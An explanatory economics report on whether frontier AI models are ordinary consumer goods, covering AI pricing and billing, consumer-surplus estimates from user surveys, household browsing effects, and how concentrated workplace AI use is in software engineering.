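# Should AI models be treated as ordinary consumer goods? Usefulness, spillovers and infrastructure in the analysis of AI markets

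## What would it mean to treat an AI model as an ordinary consumer good?

AI models such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are programs that produce text, images and code in response to instructions. Companies train them by processing enormous amounts of data on specialised chips until the models have picked up the patterns in it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models available at a given time.

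Economists, investors and regulators often reason about AI models as they would about shoes or film subscriptions. They assume that people buy what helps them, and that sales and prices show what a product is worth. This reasoning suits ordinary consumer goods, which are things people buy for their own use and whose costs and benefits fall almost entirely on the buyer and seller. Whether it suits a frontier model depends partly on what the customer is paying for, and companies sell the same model in several ways.

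### How companies sell a model

The most familiar way to use an AI model is through a chat service, an app or website where people type questions and read replies. In mid-2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* page listed a free ChatGPT plan with limits on messages, uploads and image-making, along with paid plans that had looser limits. When Go, the cheapest paid plan, launched in the United States, it was $8 a month and Plus was $20, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go*. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists three Pro plans for heavier users, at $100, $200 and $500. Subscribers pay a flat fee for a usage allowance. If they use it up, they wait for it to reset or, for some features, buy credits.

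Advertisers help fund the cheapest plans. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, cite OpenAI's announcement that ChatGPT advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August 2026. When OpenAI introduced the ads that February, free users who didn't want them could pay for Plus or Pro, or keep the free plan with a lower daily message limit.

Software developers and many large firms buy by the token, the small unit of text in which companies measure model use and often bill for it. Developers connect their own programs to the model through an API (application programming interface), a channel that lets one program send requests to another. The rate card that OpenAI publishes for large business customers sets one rate for the tokens a customer sends in, a lower one for input that the system has stored from earlier requests ("cached"), and a higher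 one for the tokens the model writes:

charge = (input tokens × input rate + cached tokens × cached rate + output tokens × output rate) ÷ 1,000,000

The rates for GPT-6 Astra, a model at the top of the range, are $10, $1 and $50 per million tokens. A customer who has a 50,000-token document summarized in 4,000 tokens pays 70 cents, of which 50 cents is for the input and 20 cents for the output. The same job costs 0.7 cents on GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model on the card.

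Companies also sell tools built on their models. The best known are coding agents, which write, test and correct software over many steps with little supervision. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) describes the product lines in Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus the company filed in October 2026 before offering shares to the public: a platform on which other firms build applications, a coding agent (Claude Code) and an agent for office work (Claude Cowork). A company can offer the same model through all of these channels. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists that model as available to subscribers, to users of Claude Code, and to developers at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

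Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, groups subscriptions, business seats and token billing as "selling access". He separates these from advertising, fees for installing AI in a customer's systems, charges for a completed result, and royalties or ownership stakes in products that AI helps to create. The textbook analysis of a market applies mostly to selling access, because in that case the customer pays to use the model itself.

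### Goods, costs and demand

A student who pays $20 a month for help with essays is buying a consumer good. A bank that pays by the token to run its customer-service line is buying an intermediate good, which is bought to produce something else, as a carmaker buys steel. The model may be identical in both cases. The distinction matters because a firm's willingness to pay depends on its own sales. If the bank loses customers, it needs fewer tokens, however good the model is. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from selling an intermediate good. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, report that about $13.1 billion of the company's $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 came from enterprise customers who pay according to use.

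Economists also sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others, and excludable if the seller can keep out people who do not pay. A sandwich has both properties, while a radio broadcast has neither, because another listener takes nothing from the rest and the station cannot shut out anyone who owns a receiver. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, place AI models in between, as "quasi-public goods". In their account, a model can serve millions of people at once at almost no extra cost, yet its owner can put it behind a paywall. They add that excludability is partly a choice. Companies such as Meta and Alibaba have released models with open weights, meaning anyone may download the numbers that make up the trained model and run it themselves.

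A trained model is non-rival, like a recipe, because copying the file costs almost nothing. But answering a question uses chips and electricity, and a chip working on one customer's request has less capacity for another's. Zhang and Zhang account for this by including a congestion point in their economic model, beyond which users get in each other's way. Message limits and usage allowances exist for much the same reason.

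The same division between the file and the answer runs through the costs. A fixed cost stays the same however much the company sells; training a model is one. A marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit, here the computing for one more answer. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) treats the cost of a token as having two parts:

cost per token = (training cost ÷ tokens served over the model's lifetime) + marginal cost per token

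The training cost per token falls as use grows, so a popular model is cheaper per token than an unpopular one that cost the same to train. By Herrera and Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers in the first half of 2026, or about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue. It spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, but that went largely towards future models, so it doesn't show what the models then on sale had cost to train.

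A demand curve shows how much people would buy at each possible price. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) uses one for AI tokens, but in inverse form, with price depending on quantity. To sell more tokens of a given quality, the company must accept a lower price for each. If the model is better, buyers will pay more per token at every quantity.

### The case for leaving an ordinary good to the market

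Suppose a buyer values a month of some AI service at $30, pays $20 for it, and the company spends $12 to supply it. The buyer gains $10 of consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. The company gains $8 before fixed costs, so together they gain $18.

The price only determines how the buyer and the company divide the gain. At $25 the buyer would gain $5 and the company $13, and the sum would still be $18, the difference between the $30 of value and the $12 of cost. A buyer who valued the service at $10 would decline it at any price that covered its cost, and would be right to, since supplying it would use $12 of resources to produce $10 of benefit. The standard argument for leaving an ordinary good to the market is that people know their own needs, so trades that create value go ahead and others do not, without anyone in government having to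 know the value or the cost.

When there are several buyers, their individual values form a demand curve. If four people value a month's subscription at $50, $30, $15 and $10, the first two subscribe at a price of $20, and their consumer surplus is $30 plus $10, or $40. At $12 the third also subscribes, and the total surplus rises to $38 plus $18 plus $3, or $59.

Four assumptions stand behind these sums, and each fits some ways of selling AI better than others.

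Treating an AI model as an ordinary consumer good assumes that the buyer can judge its quality. If a buyer pays $20 for a month's use that costs $12 to supply, but errors the buyer never notices reduce its true worth to $15, the buyer loses $5 and the joint gain is $3. Buyers can test a piece of code by running it, but they may not find out that a model has misread a clause in a lease until there is a dispute. Monthly billing lets them cancel over faults they detect, but does little to protect them from the rest. Rijo notes that Anthropic's own list of risks includes fabricated outputs, changing usage limits and the retirement of models on which customers have built their work. The method of charging can make matters worse. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) points out that payment by the token rewards suppliers for wordy answers, while a flat subscription rewards them for lowering quality to save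 costs. The paper favours payment by result, which works only where somebody can measure the result.

**The trade affects nobody else.** An externality is a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on people outside it and isn't included in the price. If the month of service imposed a $5 cost on a third person, the total gain would fall to $13, but the buyer and seller would still gain $18 between them, so they would trade just as much as before.

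**Sellers compete.** At $20 the person who values the service at $15 goes without, though supplying it would cost only $12, and $3 of possible gain disappears. A rival who charged $14 would win that customer. Without rivals the company has market power, the ability to keep prices above cost without losing its customers. The evidence on AI is mixed. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. He also reports a steep fall in the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a measure of concentration that adds up the squares of the sellers' percentage market shares and stands at 10,000 for a monopoly. It went from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, roughly the level that five equal sellers would produce. But prices of flagship models showed no clear trend, because models that work through a problem at length before answering cost far more. And the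 products are not interchangeable. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), *Demand for LLMs* (2025)

One paper, which uses data from a single online marketplace for models, finds that customers took up new models quickly but that patterns of switching differed greatly from model to model. A company without the most capable model can therefore still find buyers at a price above cost. Companies need some margin of this kind, because if competition pushed the price down to $12, none of them would recover what they had spent on training.

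**The price reflects the use.** A flat fee reflects use only loosely. A subscriber who values the month at $30 but sets the model long tasks that cost $45 to run still pays $20. The subscriber gains $10 and the company loses $25, so together they are $15 worse off. Usage allowances limit such losses, but changing them can change the real price even when the fee stays the same. In September 2026 OpenAI cut the usage included in new Pro subscriptions, citing more efficient models, but kept the fee at $200. Billing by the token follows use more closely, though a token is not a fixed amount of work. According to OpenAI's rate card, a higher reasoning effort can raise the total bill without changing the price per token. The cost of a task can also fall, and Anthropic told regulators that Claude Opus 5.5 had cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Claude Opus 5. On free plans the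 price does not reflect use at all, since the user pays nothing and an advertiser may pay instead.

### Three meanings of "ordinary"

People who treat AI as an ordinary good may mean different things by it. Analysts do it when they infer value from sales. Peterson compares the $852 billion valuation investors gave OpenAI in March 2026 with its revenue of about $2 billion a month, and finds that the valuation is 35.5 times a year's sales at that pace. Sales are a natural starting point for estimating what a company may earn, but they are a weaker guide to what its product is worth. In the example above, the buyer pays $20 for something worth $30 to them, and the joint gain is $18. A free user who sees no ads generates no sales, however much the help was worth, which is why some economists try to measure consumer surplus directly.

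Competition authorities treat AI models as ordinary consumer goods when they judge the market by prices and choice. They ask whether customers can switch, whether new sellers can enter and whether prices stay close to costs. Falling prices and several rival suppliers count as good signs, as they would in the market for televisions.

For lawmakers, treating an AI model as an ordinary consumer good means applying general product rules to it. Under those rules, a product must be reasonably safe and match the seller's description, and its maker is liable for harm that a defect causes.

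A person can accept one of these positions and reject another. Most countries apply product rules to cars, for example, and economists still count car exhaust as an externality. "Ordinary" also means something different from "normal" in the title of the widely read essay "AI as normal technology". Its sequel, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explains that normal does not mean mundane or predictable. The argument is that AI should be treated like other powerful general-purpose technologies, which spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions in the industries that use them. The essay's comparison is to electricity, which few people would call an ordinary consumer good.

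Critics of the ordinary-good approach raise three objections:

- Spillovers: frontier AI imposes costs and benefits on people who neither buy nor sell it.
- Narrow payoff: the practical gains from AI are so far concentrated in software engineering, so sales reveal little about its usefulness to everyone else.
- Infrastructure: a frontier model works less like a finished product than like a shared resource whose value comes mostly from the many activities it makes possible.

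## How much is AI worth to the people who use it?

The best case for treating AI as an ordinary consumer good comes from users who put a price on losing it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults in July 2025 and March 2026. They recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched the sample to the US census by age, gender and ethnicity. Anyone who had never used generative AI dropped out after the opening questions. After removing unreliable responses, the economists had 1,491 users in the first wave and 1,908 in the second.

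Each person accepted or rejected a single offer of money to go without ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and all similar tools for a month, starting the next morning. The amount was randomly set at $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500.

Willingness to accept is the smallest sum a person would take to give something up. Economists prefer it to willingness to pay when people already have the thing. For a paid service, it also equals consumer surplus, because a subscriber who gives up the service stops paying for it. If ChatGPT Plus is worth $50 a month to someone who pays $20, then $30 would make up for losing it, which is also the surplus they get from subscribing. The same team explains this reasoning on *What is generative AI worth?*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab web page where it publishes new survey waves.

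### From yes-or-no answers to a dollar value

One answer says little about one person. Somebody who refuses $20 might want $21 or $2,000. But because the offers were random, the seven groups are alike in other respects, and the share of each group that accepts traces out a curve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted a logit, an S-shaped function that keeps the predicted share between 0 and 1:

share accepting an offer of p dollars = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))

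Here α sets how willing people are in general and β sets how fast acceptance rises with the offer. Half of users accept when α + β ln p equals zero, so the median is:

median = e^(−α/β)

In March 2026 it was $11.48 a month. The mean takes more work. A person who wants $30 would refuse $1, $2 and so on up to $29, so adding up the share of refusals at every dollar amount gives the average valuation. In symbols it is the area under the refusal curve, up to the highest offer:

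mean = ∫ from 0 to 500 of (1 − share accepting p) dp

This came to $124.50, about eleven times the median.

The mean is far above the median because acceptance rises very slowly as the payment increases. The published median and mean imply an α of about −1 and a β of about 0.41. On that curve, 27% of users would give up AI for a month for $1 and 56% would do it for $20, but 29% would turn down $100. The part of the curve above $100 supplies about $86 of the $124.50 mean, so most of the average value comes from a minority of users.

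Frequency of use best predicts which group a person belongs to. The median valuation was $36.90 higher for regular users than for infrequent ones, after allowing for other differences. Using AI at work added $9.10, and having a paid subscription added only $2.90. People who used AI for information, practical guidance, technical help or self-expression also valued it more, while using it for writing or creating images made no measurable difference.

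### From one user to the whole country

To get a national total, Brynjolfsson and colleagues multiplied the mean by the number of users. They took the user count from a separate survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, in which the share of American adults using generative AI reached 56% in late 2025:

$124.50 a month × 115.3 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion a year

The same calculation for 2025, with a mean of $98 and 98.8 million users, gives $116 billion. Of the $56 billion increase, about $31 billion came from higher valuations, $20 billion from new users and the remaining $5 billion from the combination of the two.

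The total depends a good deal on the user count. In slides for a talk, Collis multiplied the same $98 by 82.3 million users and got $97 billion for 2024. He and Brynjolfsson gave that figure in the Wall Street Journal in August 2025, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). The $116 billion estimate is higher only because it counts more users.

A third wave, in July 2026, put the total at $183 billion. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the growth came from having more users.

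The $500 cap matters even more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call it conservative, since 12% of respondents refused even the highest offer and some of them would have held out for more. But with β below 1, the area under the refusal curve keeps growing without limit as the cap rises. The fitted curve therefore has no finite mean until somebody picks a cap, and the choice drives the answer:

| Highest sum counted | Mean per user per month | US total per year |
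|---|---|---|
| $200 | $64 | $89 billion |
| $500 (as published) | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | about $200 | about $280 billion |

The last row extends the curve beyond the offers respondents saw. Its estimate may well be too high, because the curve implies that about 18% would refuse $500, but the paper reports 12%.

The median needs no cap, so it is the safer guide to what AI is worth to a typical user. If every user valued AI at the median, the national total would be about $16 billion. How fast the median grew is less certain, because the paper gives the 2025 figure as $3.39 in the table of results and $2.27 elsewhere in the text. It rose about threefold in eight months by the first figure and about fivefold by the second. The median has clearly risen, though, since a smaller survey of 502 people in December 2024 put it at just 52 cents.

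### How far to trust the number

Nobody in the survey received the money or lost access to ChatGPT. People often answer differently when the choice is real, as it was in *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment with personalised chatbots. Participants named the most they would pay for a week's subscription to each of four assistants. The researchers then picked one assistant at random and sold the participant a subscription at cost, but only if the bid was at least that much. Since the bid could not change the price, people did best by bidding honestly. Otherwise they risked missing a bargain by bidding too low or overpaying by bidding too high.

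Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that answers to hypothetical questions may be biased, and they leave a check against real choices to future work. They argue that any bias probably affected both waves, so the estimated increase is more reliable than the estimated level. This is reasonable as long as growing familiarity with chatbots did not change how people answer such questions.

Other weaknesses could make the estimate too low. A month without AI is fairly easy to plan around, so people might want more than twelve times as much to give it up for a year. Respondents may also have forgotten the AI inside search engines and customer-service systems. The estimate could also be too high, because people who fill in online surveys are probably more digitally engaged than most. People also generally ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the $124.50 is no guide to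 what a company could charge.

The paper's comparison of the $172 billion with $14.2 billion in revenue also needs care. It concludes from the ratio, about twelve to one, that users keep most of the gains. But the $172 billion is for the United States, while the $14.2 billion is worldwide consumer revenue for 2025, which the economists took from a July 2025 forecast by the research firm Gartner. Americans paid only part of that revenue, so using the worldwide figure makes the gap look smaller than it is. The gap looks larger, however, because revenue was growing fast and a 2025 figure is too low for 2026. It also looks larger because nearly half of the respondents used AI for their jobs, so some of the value they reported comes from AI that employers buy under business contracts, which the $14.2 billion leaves out.

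None of these corrections seems likely to reverse the conclusion on its own, though a much lower cap combined with newer revenue figures would shrink the ratio considerably. It would also not be surprising if users gained more than AI companies, since the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only around 3% of the social returns from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century.

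Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Respondents used 2.6 products on average, and using more did not raise the valuation. The economists see this as a hint that typical users can easily substitute one chatbot for another, which matters to investors. The sample had only about 350 Claude users, so the test could have missed a modest difference, but the inference fits with respondents' use of several products.

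If it is right, then the $124.50 measures the loss of every chatbot at once. Someone who lost only ChatGPT could switch to Gemini and be nearly as well off. This fits the ordinary-good view, in which competition between similar products leaves much of the value with buyers. It also means that the total can't be divided among the companies as revenue they might one day collect. The total also doesn't show how much more a frontier model is worth than a cheaper one, because the survey offered no choice between them.

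### Why GDP shows so little of this

Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up the prices of the finished goods and services a country produces. Free use of a chatbot therefore adds nothing to household spending, and what advertisers pay to reach free users counts as a cost of selling other products. A $20 subscription adds $20, whether the subscriber values it at $25 or $500.

GDP can fall when people become better off. Suppose a family cancels a $30-a-month homework service because a free chatbot helps their child just as well. The family is $30 a month better off, but total spending falls by that amount unless they buy something else.

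GDP also excludes unpaid work at home. It includes a hired tutor's wage but not the evening a parent spends explaining fractions. An hour saved on a tax form or a repair therefore does not count towards GDP unless the person uses it to earn or spend money.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues want statistical agencies to supplement GDP with a measure called GDP-B (the B stands for benefits), which uses consumer surplus to capture value that GDP misses. GDP remains the better guide to output and income. Consumer surplus cannot be used to pay wages or taxes, and it counts only what users gain, so it leaves out harms and benefits to third parties.

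### What people do with AI outside work

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that about 70% of consumer ChatGPT use is unrelated to paid work. The underlying study, by Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, put the share at 73% of messages. National Review quotes their view that, compared with its impact on paid work, AI's impact outside work is "on a similar scale and possibly larger."

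ChatGPT use has shifted further towards private life. Work-related messages on consumer accounts fell steadily as a share of the total between July 2024 and December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the first quarter of 2026 continued in line with past trends. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task at work as outside it, where they mostly ask for information or advice.

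These figures cover only accounts that individuals manage. The latest release, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), excludes company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it cannot show how total AI use divides between home and work. The figures are also counts of messages, so a joke counts as much as a question that saves someone a trip to the doctor.

Outside researchers have found a similar pattern with different data. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected the complete chat histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, a total of 202,590 conversations. Personal use made up 55–64% in every country, and coursework was about as common as work, so work made up roughly a fifth. Use also reflected local needs, with translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, health in India and Brazil, and current affairs in Nigeria.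 The participants did paid online micro-work and two-thirds were men, so they don't represent their countries. Office work is probably rarer among them than among other adults.

### Time saved at home

Chat logs record what people ask AI, but not whether the answers change anything in their lives. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, looked for such changes in the web browsing of American households from 2021 to 2024, using data from Comscore, which tracks home computers with their owners' consent. The economists sorted about 160,000 websites into productive ones (search, education, job hunting, shopping), leisure ones (social media, games, streaming) and mixed ones.

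Comparing users with non-users would mislead, because someone who has just lost a job might start using ChatGPT to write cover letters and also spend more time on job sites, without the first causing the second. Blank and colleagues therefore measured how much time each household spent in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, on sites whose work a chatbot could do, such as Wikipedia or the study site Quizlet. This predicted which households later adopted ChatGPT. They then compared browsing in 2022 and 2024 and attributed to ChatGPT only the changes that tracked predicted adoption. In the year before ChatGPT's release, the browsing of households with different 2021 habits had shown no sign of diverging, which supports the method.

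By this estimate, adopting ChatGPT raised the leisure share of browsing time by about 31 percentage points and left the time spent on productive sites unchanged. Leisure browsing rose about 4.5-fold, but the margin of error is very wide, from roughly 1.1-fold to 18-fold.

The time savings are inferred, because the data don't show how long any task took or whether anyone finished it. Blank and colleagues used rainy weather, which keeps people indoors, to estimate what people usually do with extra time online. They found that a 10% rise in total browsing goes with a rise of about 9% in productive browsing and 14% in leisure browsing. If that pattern had held, the jump in leisure browsing would have come with a 2.8-fold rise in productive browsing. There was no such rise, so they conclude that households were getting their online chores done faster.

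The economists estimate an efficiency gain of 76% to 176%, but this depends heavily on their model's assumptions. If ChatGPT improves leisure a quarter as much as it improves chores, the estimate is 85% under their middle assumption about how quickly extra time loses its value, 34% under another assumption they consider, and less than 2% at the edge of their range.

The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size. In the half-hours when households used ChatGPT, they spent about 80% of their browsing time on productive sites, 25 percentage points more than similar households that never used it. The data don't cover phones or anything after 2024. In Augmented Returns' *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home*, Schubert argues that lawmakers should weigh these private benefits. His example is a New York bill that would stop chatbots from giving some kinds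 of medical and legal advice, which would protect professionals' jobs but leave everyone who wants the advice worse off.

The benefits reach some households much more than others. These are the shares that Blank and colleagues found had ever used ChatGPT on a home computer:

| Households | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| High income | 12.0% | 20.3% |
| Young | 14.1% | 24.1% |
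| Old | 6.3% | 10.6% |

The income gap grew from 4.9 to 7.0 percentage points and the age gap from 7.8 to 13.5, which the authors describe as a widening divide. But poorer households were catching up in relative terms. High-income households were at first 1.7 times as likely as poorer ones to have used ChatGPT, and later 1.5 times as likely. The age gap may have started to close since then. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that people over 35 were sending a larger share of messages than a year earlier in almost every country.

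Older people who do use AI also seem to get more out of it. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, valuations rose with age after controlling for other factors, while income made little difference.

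## Is AI use at work concentrated in software engineering?

Whether AI use at work is concentrated among programmers, as critics argue, depends on whether one counts users or conversations. People in computing jobs are a small minority of those who use AI at work, but computing tasks make up about a third of conversations on one major service, Anthropic's Claude. Both measures count use, and someone can use AI every day without producing more or raising their employer's profits.

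### Businesses, workers and hours

Adoption is the share of people or firms that use AI at all. The lowest figures come from businesses. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25.0% of US business establishments use AI, based on a Census Bureau survey. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms, and official statistics count many software companies as publishers.

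A survey of establishments gives every workplace the same weight, whatever its size. Suppose a town has nine shops with four workers each and one insurer with 400. If only the insurer uses AI, adoption is 10% of establishments, but 92% of the town's workers have an employer that uses it. In practice, large workplaces do have higher adoption, and Lichtenberg notes that growth has slowed among workplaces with fewer than ten employees.

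Surveys of workers therefore give much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) finds that about 18% of firms and about 41% of workers were using AI at the end of 2025. Firm size probably explains only part of the gap. Some employees use a chatbot on their own initiative, and the manager who fills in the Census form may not know. The Census Bureau also changed its question in November 2025 to cover AI use in any business function, so its newer figures are not directly comparable with the older ones.

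The two kinds of survey agree better on which industries lead. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares workers' answers in a 2024 European survey with the share of firms using AI, across 303 combinations of industry and country. The correlation is 0.86, out of a maximum of 1. The European question covers any AI that simplifies mental tasks or makes recommendations, so some workers who answered yes may have had older software in mind.

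American employees report using AI at work more each year. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% used it at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily, according to Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), which presents Gallup polling results. A year earlier, the figures were 45% and 10%, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, which also reported that 76% of employees in technology or information systems used AI at work. In South Korea, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) finds that 51.8% of workers have used generative AI for their jobs, with higher rates among higher earners.

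"A few times a year" is a low threshold for counting someone as a user, and adoption rates don't measure how much users rely on AI. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports both adoption and share of work hours for May 2026, using a tracker run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. That month, 45.2% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but it accounted for only 6.3% of all work hours. If users work the same hours as everyone else, they spend about 14% of their work time using it, or five and a half hours of a 40-hour week.

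Some fields outside software are above the 6.3% average. In the second quarter of 2026, generative AI assisted 10.1% of work hours in life, physical and social science jobs, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (2026), a series in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's public database. The share was 8.2% in administrative and support services, an industry that includes call centres, temp agencies and cleaning firms. Both shares had roughly tripled in a year. But the shares can change sharply between quarters (the science figure had been 12.7% one quarter earlier), so no single reading deserves much weight.

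### What workers use AI for

The same three economists, joined by Tyler Schumacher, have also measured use task by task. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) draws on four rounds of a national online survey between August 2025 and May 2026. Nearly 14,000 workers took part, according to the economists' short summary of the same title (Equitable Growth, 2026).

They started from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Labor Department that lists about 2,000 detailed work activities and rates how important each is to each occupation. Nobody would answer 2,000 questions. So each respondent first typed in a job title, which the survey software matched to an occupation. It then displayed the ten activities that O*NET rates most important for that occupation, and the respondent ticked the ones they really do, 4.7 on average. Finally, people who use AI at work ticked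 the activities it regularly helps them with. For every task this gives:

adoption rate = workers who use AI for the task ÷ workers who do the task

Bick and colleagues call AI use at work "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, weighted by size, over 20% of workers use AI, but only about 16% of occupations have adoption rates above 70%. Among tasks, two in five have adoption rates above 20%, fewer than 3% exceed 50%, and none reaches 70%.

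AI adoption can pass 80% in whole occupations even when no task reaches 70%, because people in the same occupation may use AI for different tasks. Suppose ten analysts all do the same five tasks, and each uses AI for two of them, but not the same two. Adoption in the occupation is 100%, since all ten use AI, but average adoption across the tasks is only 40%.

Computing jobs have the highest rates of AI use. Computer and information research scientists lead at 87.3%, followed by information security analysts, network administrators and programmers. But four of the top ten occupations are outside computing: public relations specialists (80.4%), personal financial advisers and chief executives (both 79.7%), and market research analysts (78.7%). Software developers are eighth, at 78.8%. The order within so narrow a range means little given the survey's margin of error, but several other professions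 have clearly taken up AI about as widely as programmers have.

The tasks with the highest reported AI use are similarly mixed. Reading documents for technical information comes first at 61.3%, just ahead of preparing research reports and designing integrated computer systems. No respondent reported using AI to drive a truck, collect specimens from patients or present a menu to customers. AI is used mainly for work with information, which includes software, rather than for work with objects or people.

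The survey probably misses some use. It covers only ten tasks per occupation, and people can report only the AI they notice, so they may leave out features such as the sentences an email program suggests. Bick and colleagues therefore treat their overall adoption figures as a lower bound.

### Predicted and actual use

Before anyone had such data, economists relied on exposure, a prediction of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist. The best-known exposure scores, by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, are based on judgements of whether a language model as capable as GPT-4 could at least double a worker's productivity on a task. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks judged to meet this threshold. The three versions of the scores assume progressively more capable AI.

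Bick and colleagues tested how much of the variation in actual AI adoption between occupations each of six scores explains (its R²). They report a range of 5% to 53%, although their charts include a 2018 score, built for an earlier generation of machine learning, that explains less than 1%. The most cautious Eloundou score explains 5% and the most generous explains 50%. The best score, at 53%, compares the abilities each occupation requires with those AI has demonstrated. AI use is also higher in Korean occupations that score higher on an index of the same design, according to *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*.

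Some of the misses are very large. Here are the adoption rates that the most generous Eloundou score would lead one to expect, next to those that workers reported:

| Occupation | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54.0% | 7.6% |
| Medical secretaries | 61.0% | 16.8% |
| Bank tellers | 51.8% | 18.1% |
| Chief executives | 52.4% | 79.7% |
| Special education teachers | 38.6% | 70.9% |
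| Construction equipment operators | 19.5% | 60.7% |

The first three jobs involve routine office work that AI could often do. Bick and colleagues suggest that confidential records, compliance rules and fixed procedures keep these workers from using it more, and that people with more freedom over how they work find uses nobody predicted. That is plausible for executives and teachers, but the figure for construction equipment operators is harder to believe. The analysis allows occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and a rate of 60% among 20 people has a margin of error of about plus or minus 21 percentage points. A list of the largest gaps will also tend to include some that are large by chance.

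Exposure predicts individual use much less well, because people who do nearly the same job can differ in whether they use AI. A person's exact occupation explains less than 18% of the variation in who uses AI, and exposure scores explain 8% or 9%. For use on a particular task, the task itself explains about 11% of the variation. Adding age, sex, race and education raises that to only 13%, but accounting for each person's general tendency to use AI raises it to 44%.

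Experience may be part of the reason. Among current users with similar jobs, those who were already using AI six months earlier use it for 0.4 more tasks. But keen people start earlier, so this is weak evidence that experience itself increases use. Bick and colleagues also looked at the rest of each worker's job. Someone whose other duties include writing research reports has more reason to learn AI than someone whose other duties are physical, regardless of enthusiasm. The economists predicted each worker's AI use on those other tasks from what other people doing them report. A rise of 10 percentage points in use on a worker's other tasks went with a rise of 5.4 to 7.0 points on the task in question. The method assumes that enthusiasts don't choose jobs with duties suited to AI, which is doubtful, especially for the 7.0 estimate, which ignores occupation. If the effect is real, people who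 use AI for one part of their work should go on to use it for others.

### What Claude's conversation logs contain

AI companies have records of what customers actually type, which surveys cannot provide. For the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic has its own model match each conversation in an anonymised sample to an O*NET task. Tasks belong to occupations, so Anthropic can then total the conversations by type of job.

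Software accounts for a much larger share of use in Anthropic's data. Anthropic (2026) found in its January report that computer and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, made up 34% of conversations on its chat service in November 2025 and 46% of the traffic that businesses sent through the API. Correcting software errors was the most common task in both, at 6% of chats and a tenth of API traffic. In chat, the computing share had fallen from a peak of 40% in March 2025, while education had grown from 9% in January 2025 to 15%. In the API, the computing share had risen slightly from 44% in August, and office and administrative work had also risen, to 13%.

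In its June 2026 report, Anthropic attributed roughly 30% of Claude use to computer and mathematical occupations, which make up 4% of US employment. Software's share looks much smaller in the report's breakdown of conversations by what Claude produced. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth of outputs in chat and in Cowork, its agent for office tasks. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%.

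The two figures differ partly because one counts tasks and the other counts outputs. If a developer asks why a database is slow and Claude explains, the task is computing but the output is an explanation. The output count excludes Claude Code, the product programmers use most heavily, so one sixth understates code's share of Claude's work as a whole. It also includes private use, which accounts for about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and nearly half at weekends.

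Even a perfect record of Claude's conversations would not describe the economy, because customers choose suppliers for particular jobs. Anthropic is known for its coding tools, and it attracts programmers accordingly. About 9,700 Claude users answered the survey in the June report, and only 12% of them were women. The contrast with other suppliers is stark. Bick and colleagues put records from three companies on a common list of 332 tasks and set them beside their own survey:

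| Share of AI use | Survey | ChatGPT | Claude | Microsoft Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing computer systems or applications | 2.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% |
| Editing written materials | 0.1% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| Gathering information from sources | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% |
| Directing an organisation's operations | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
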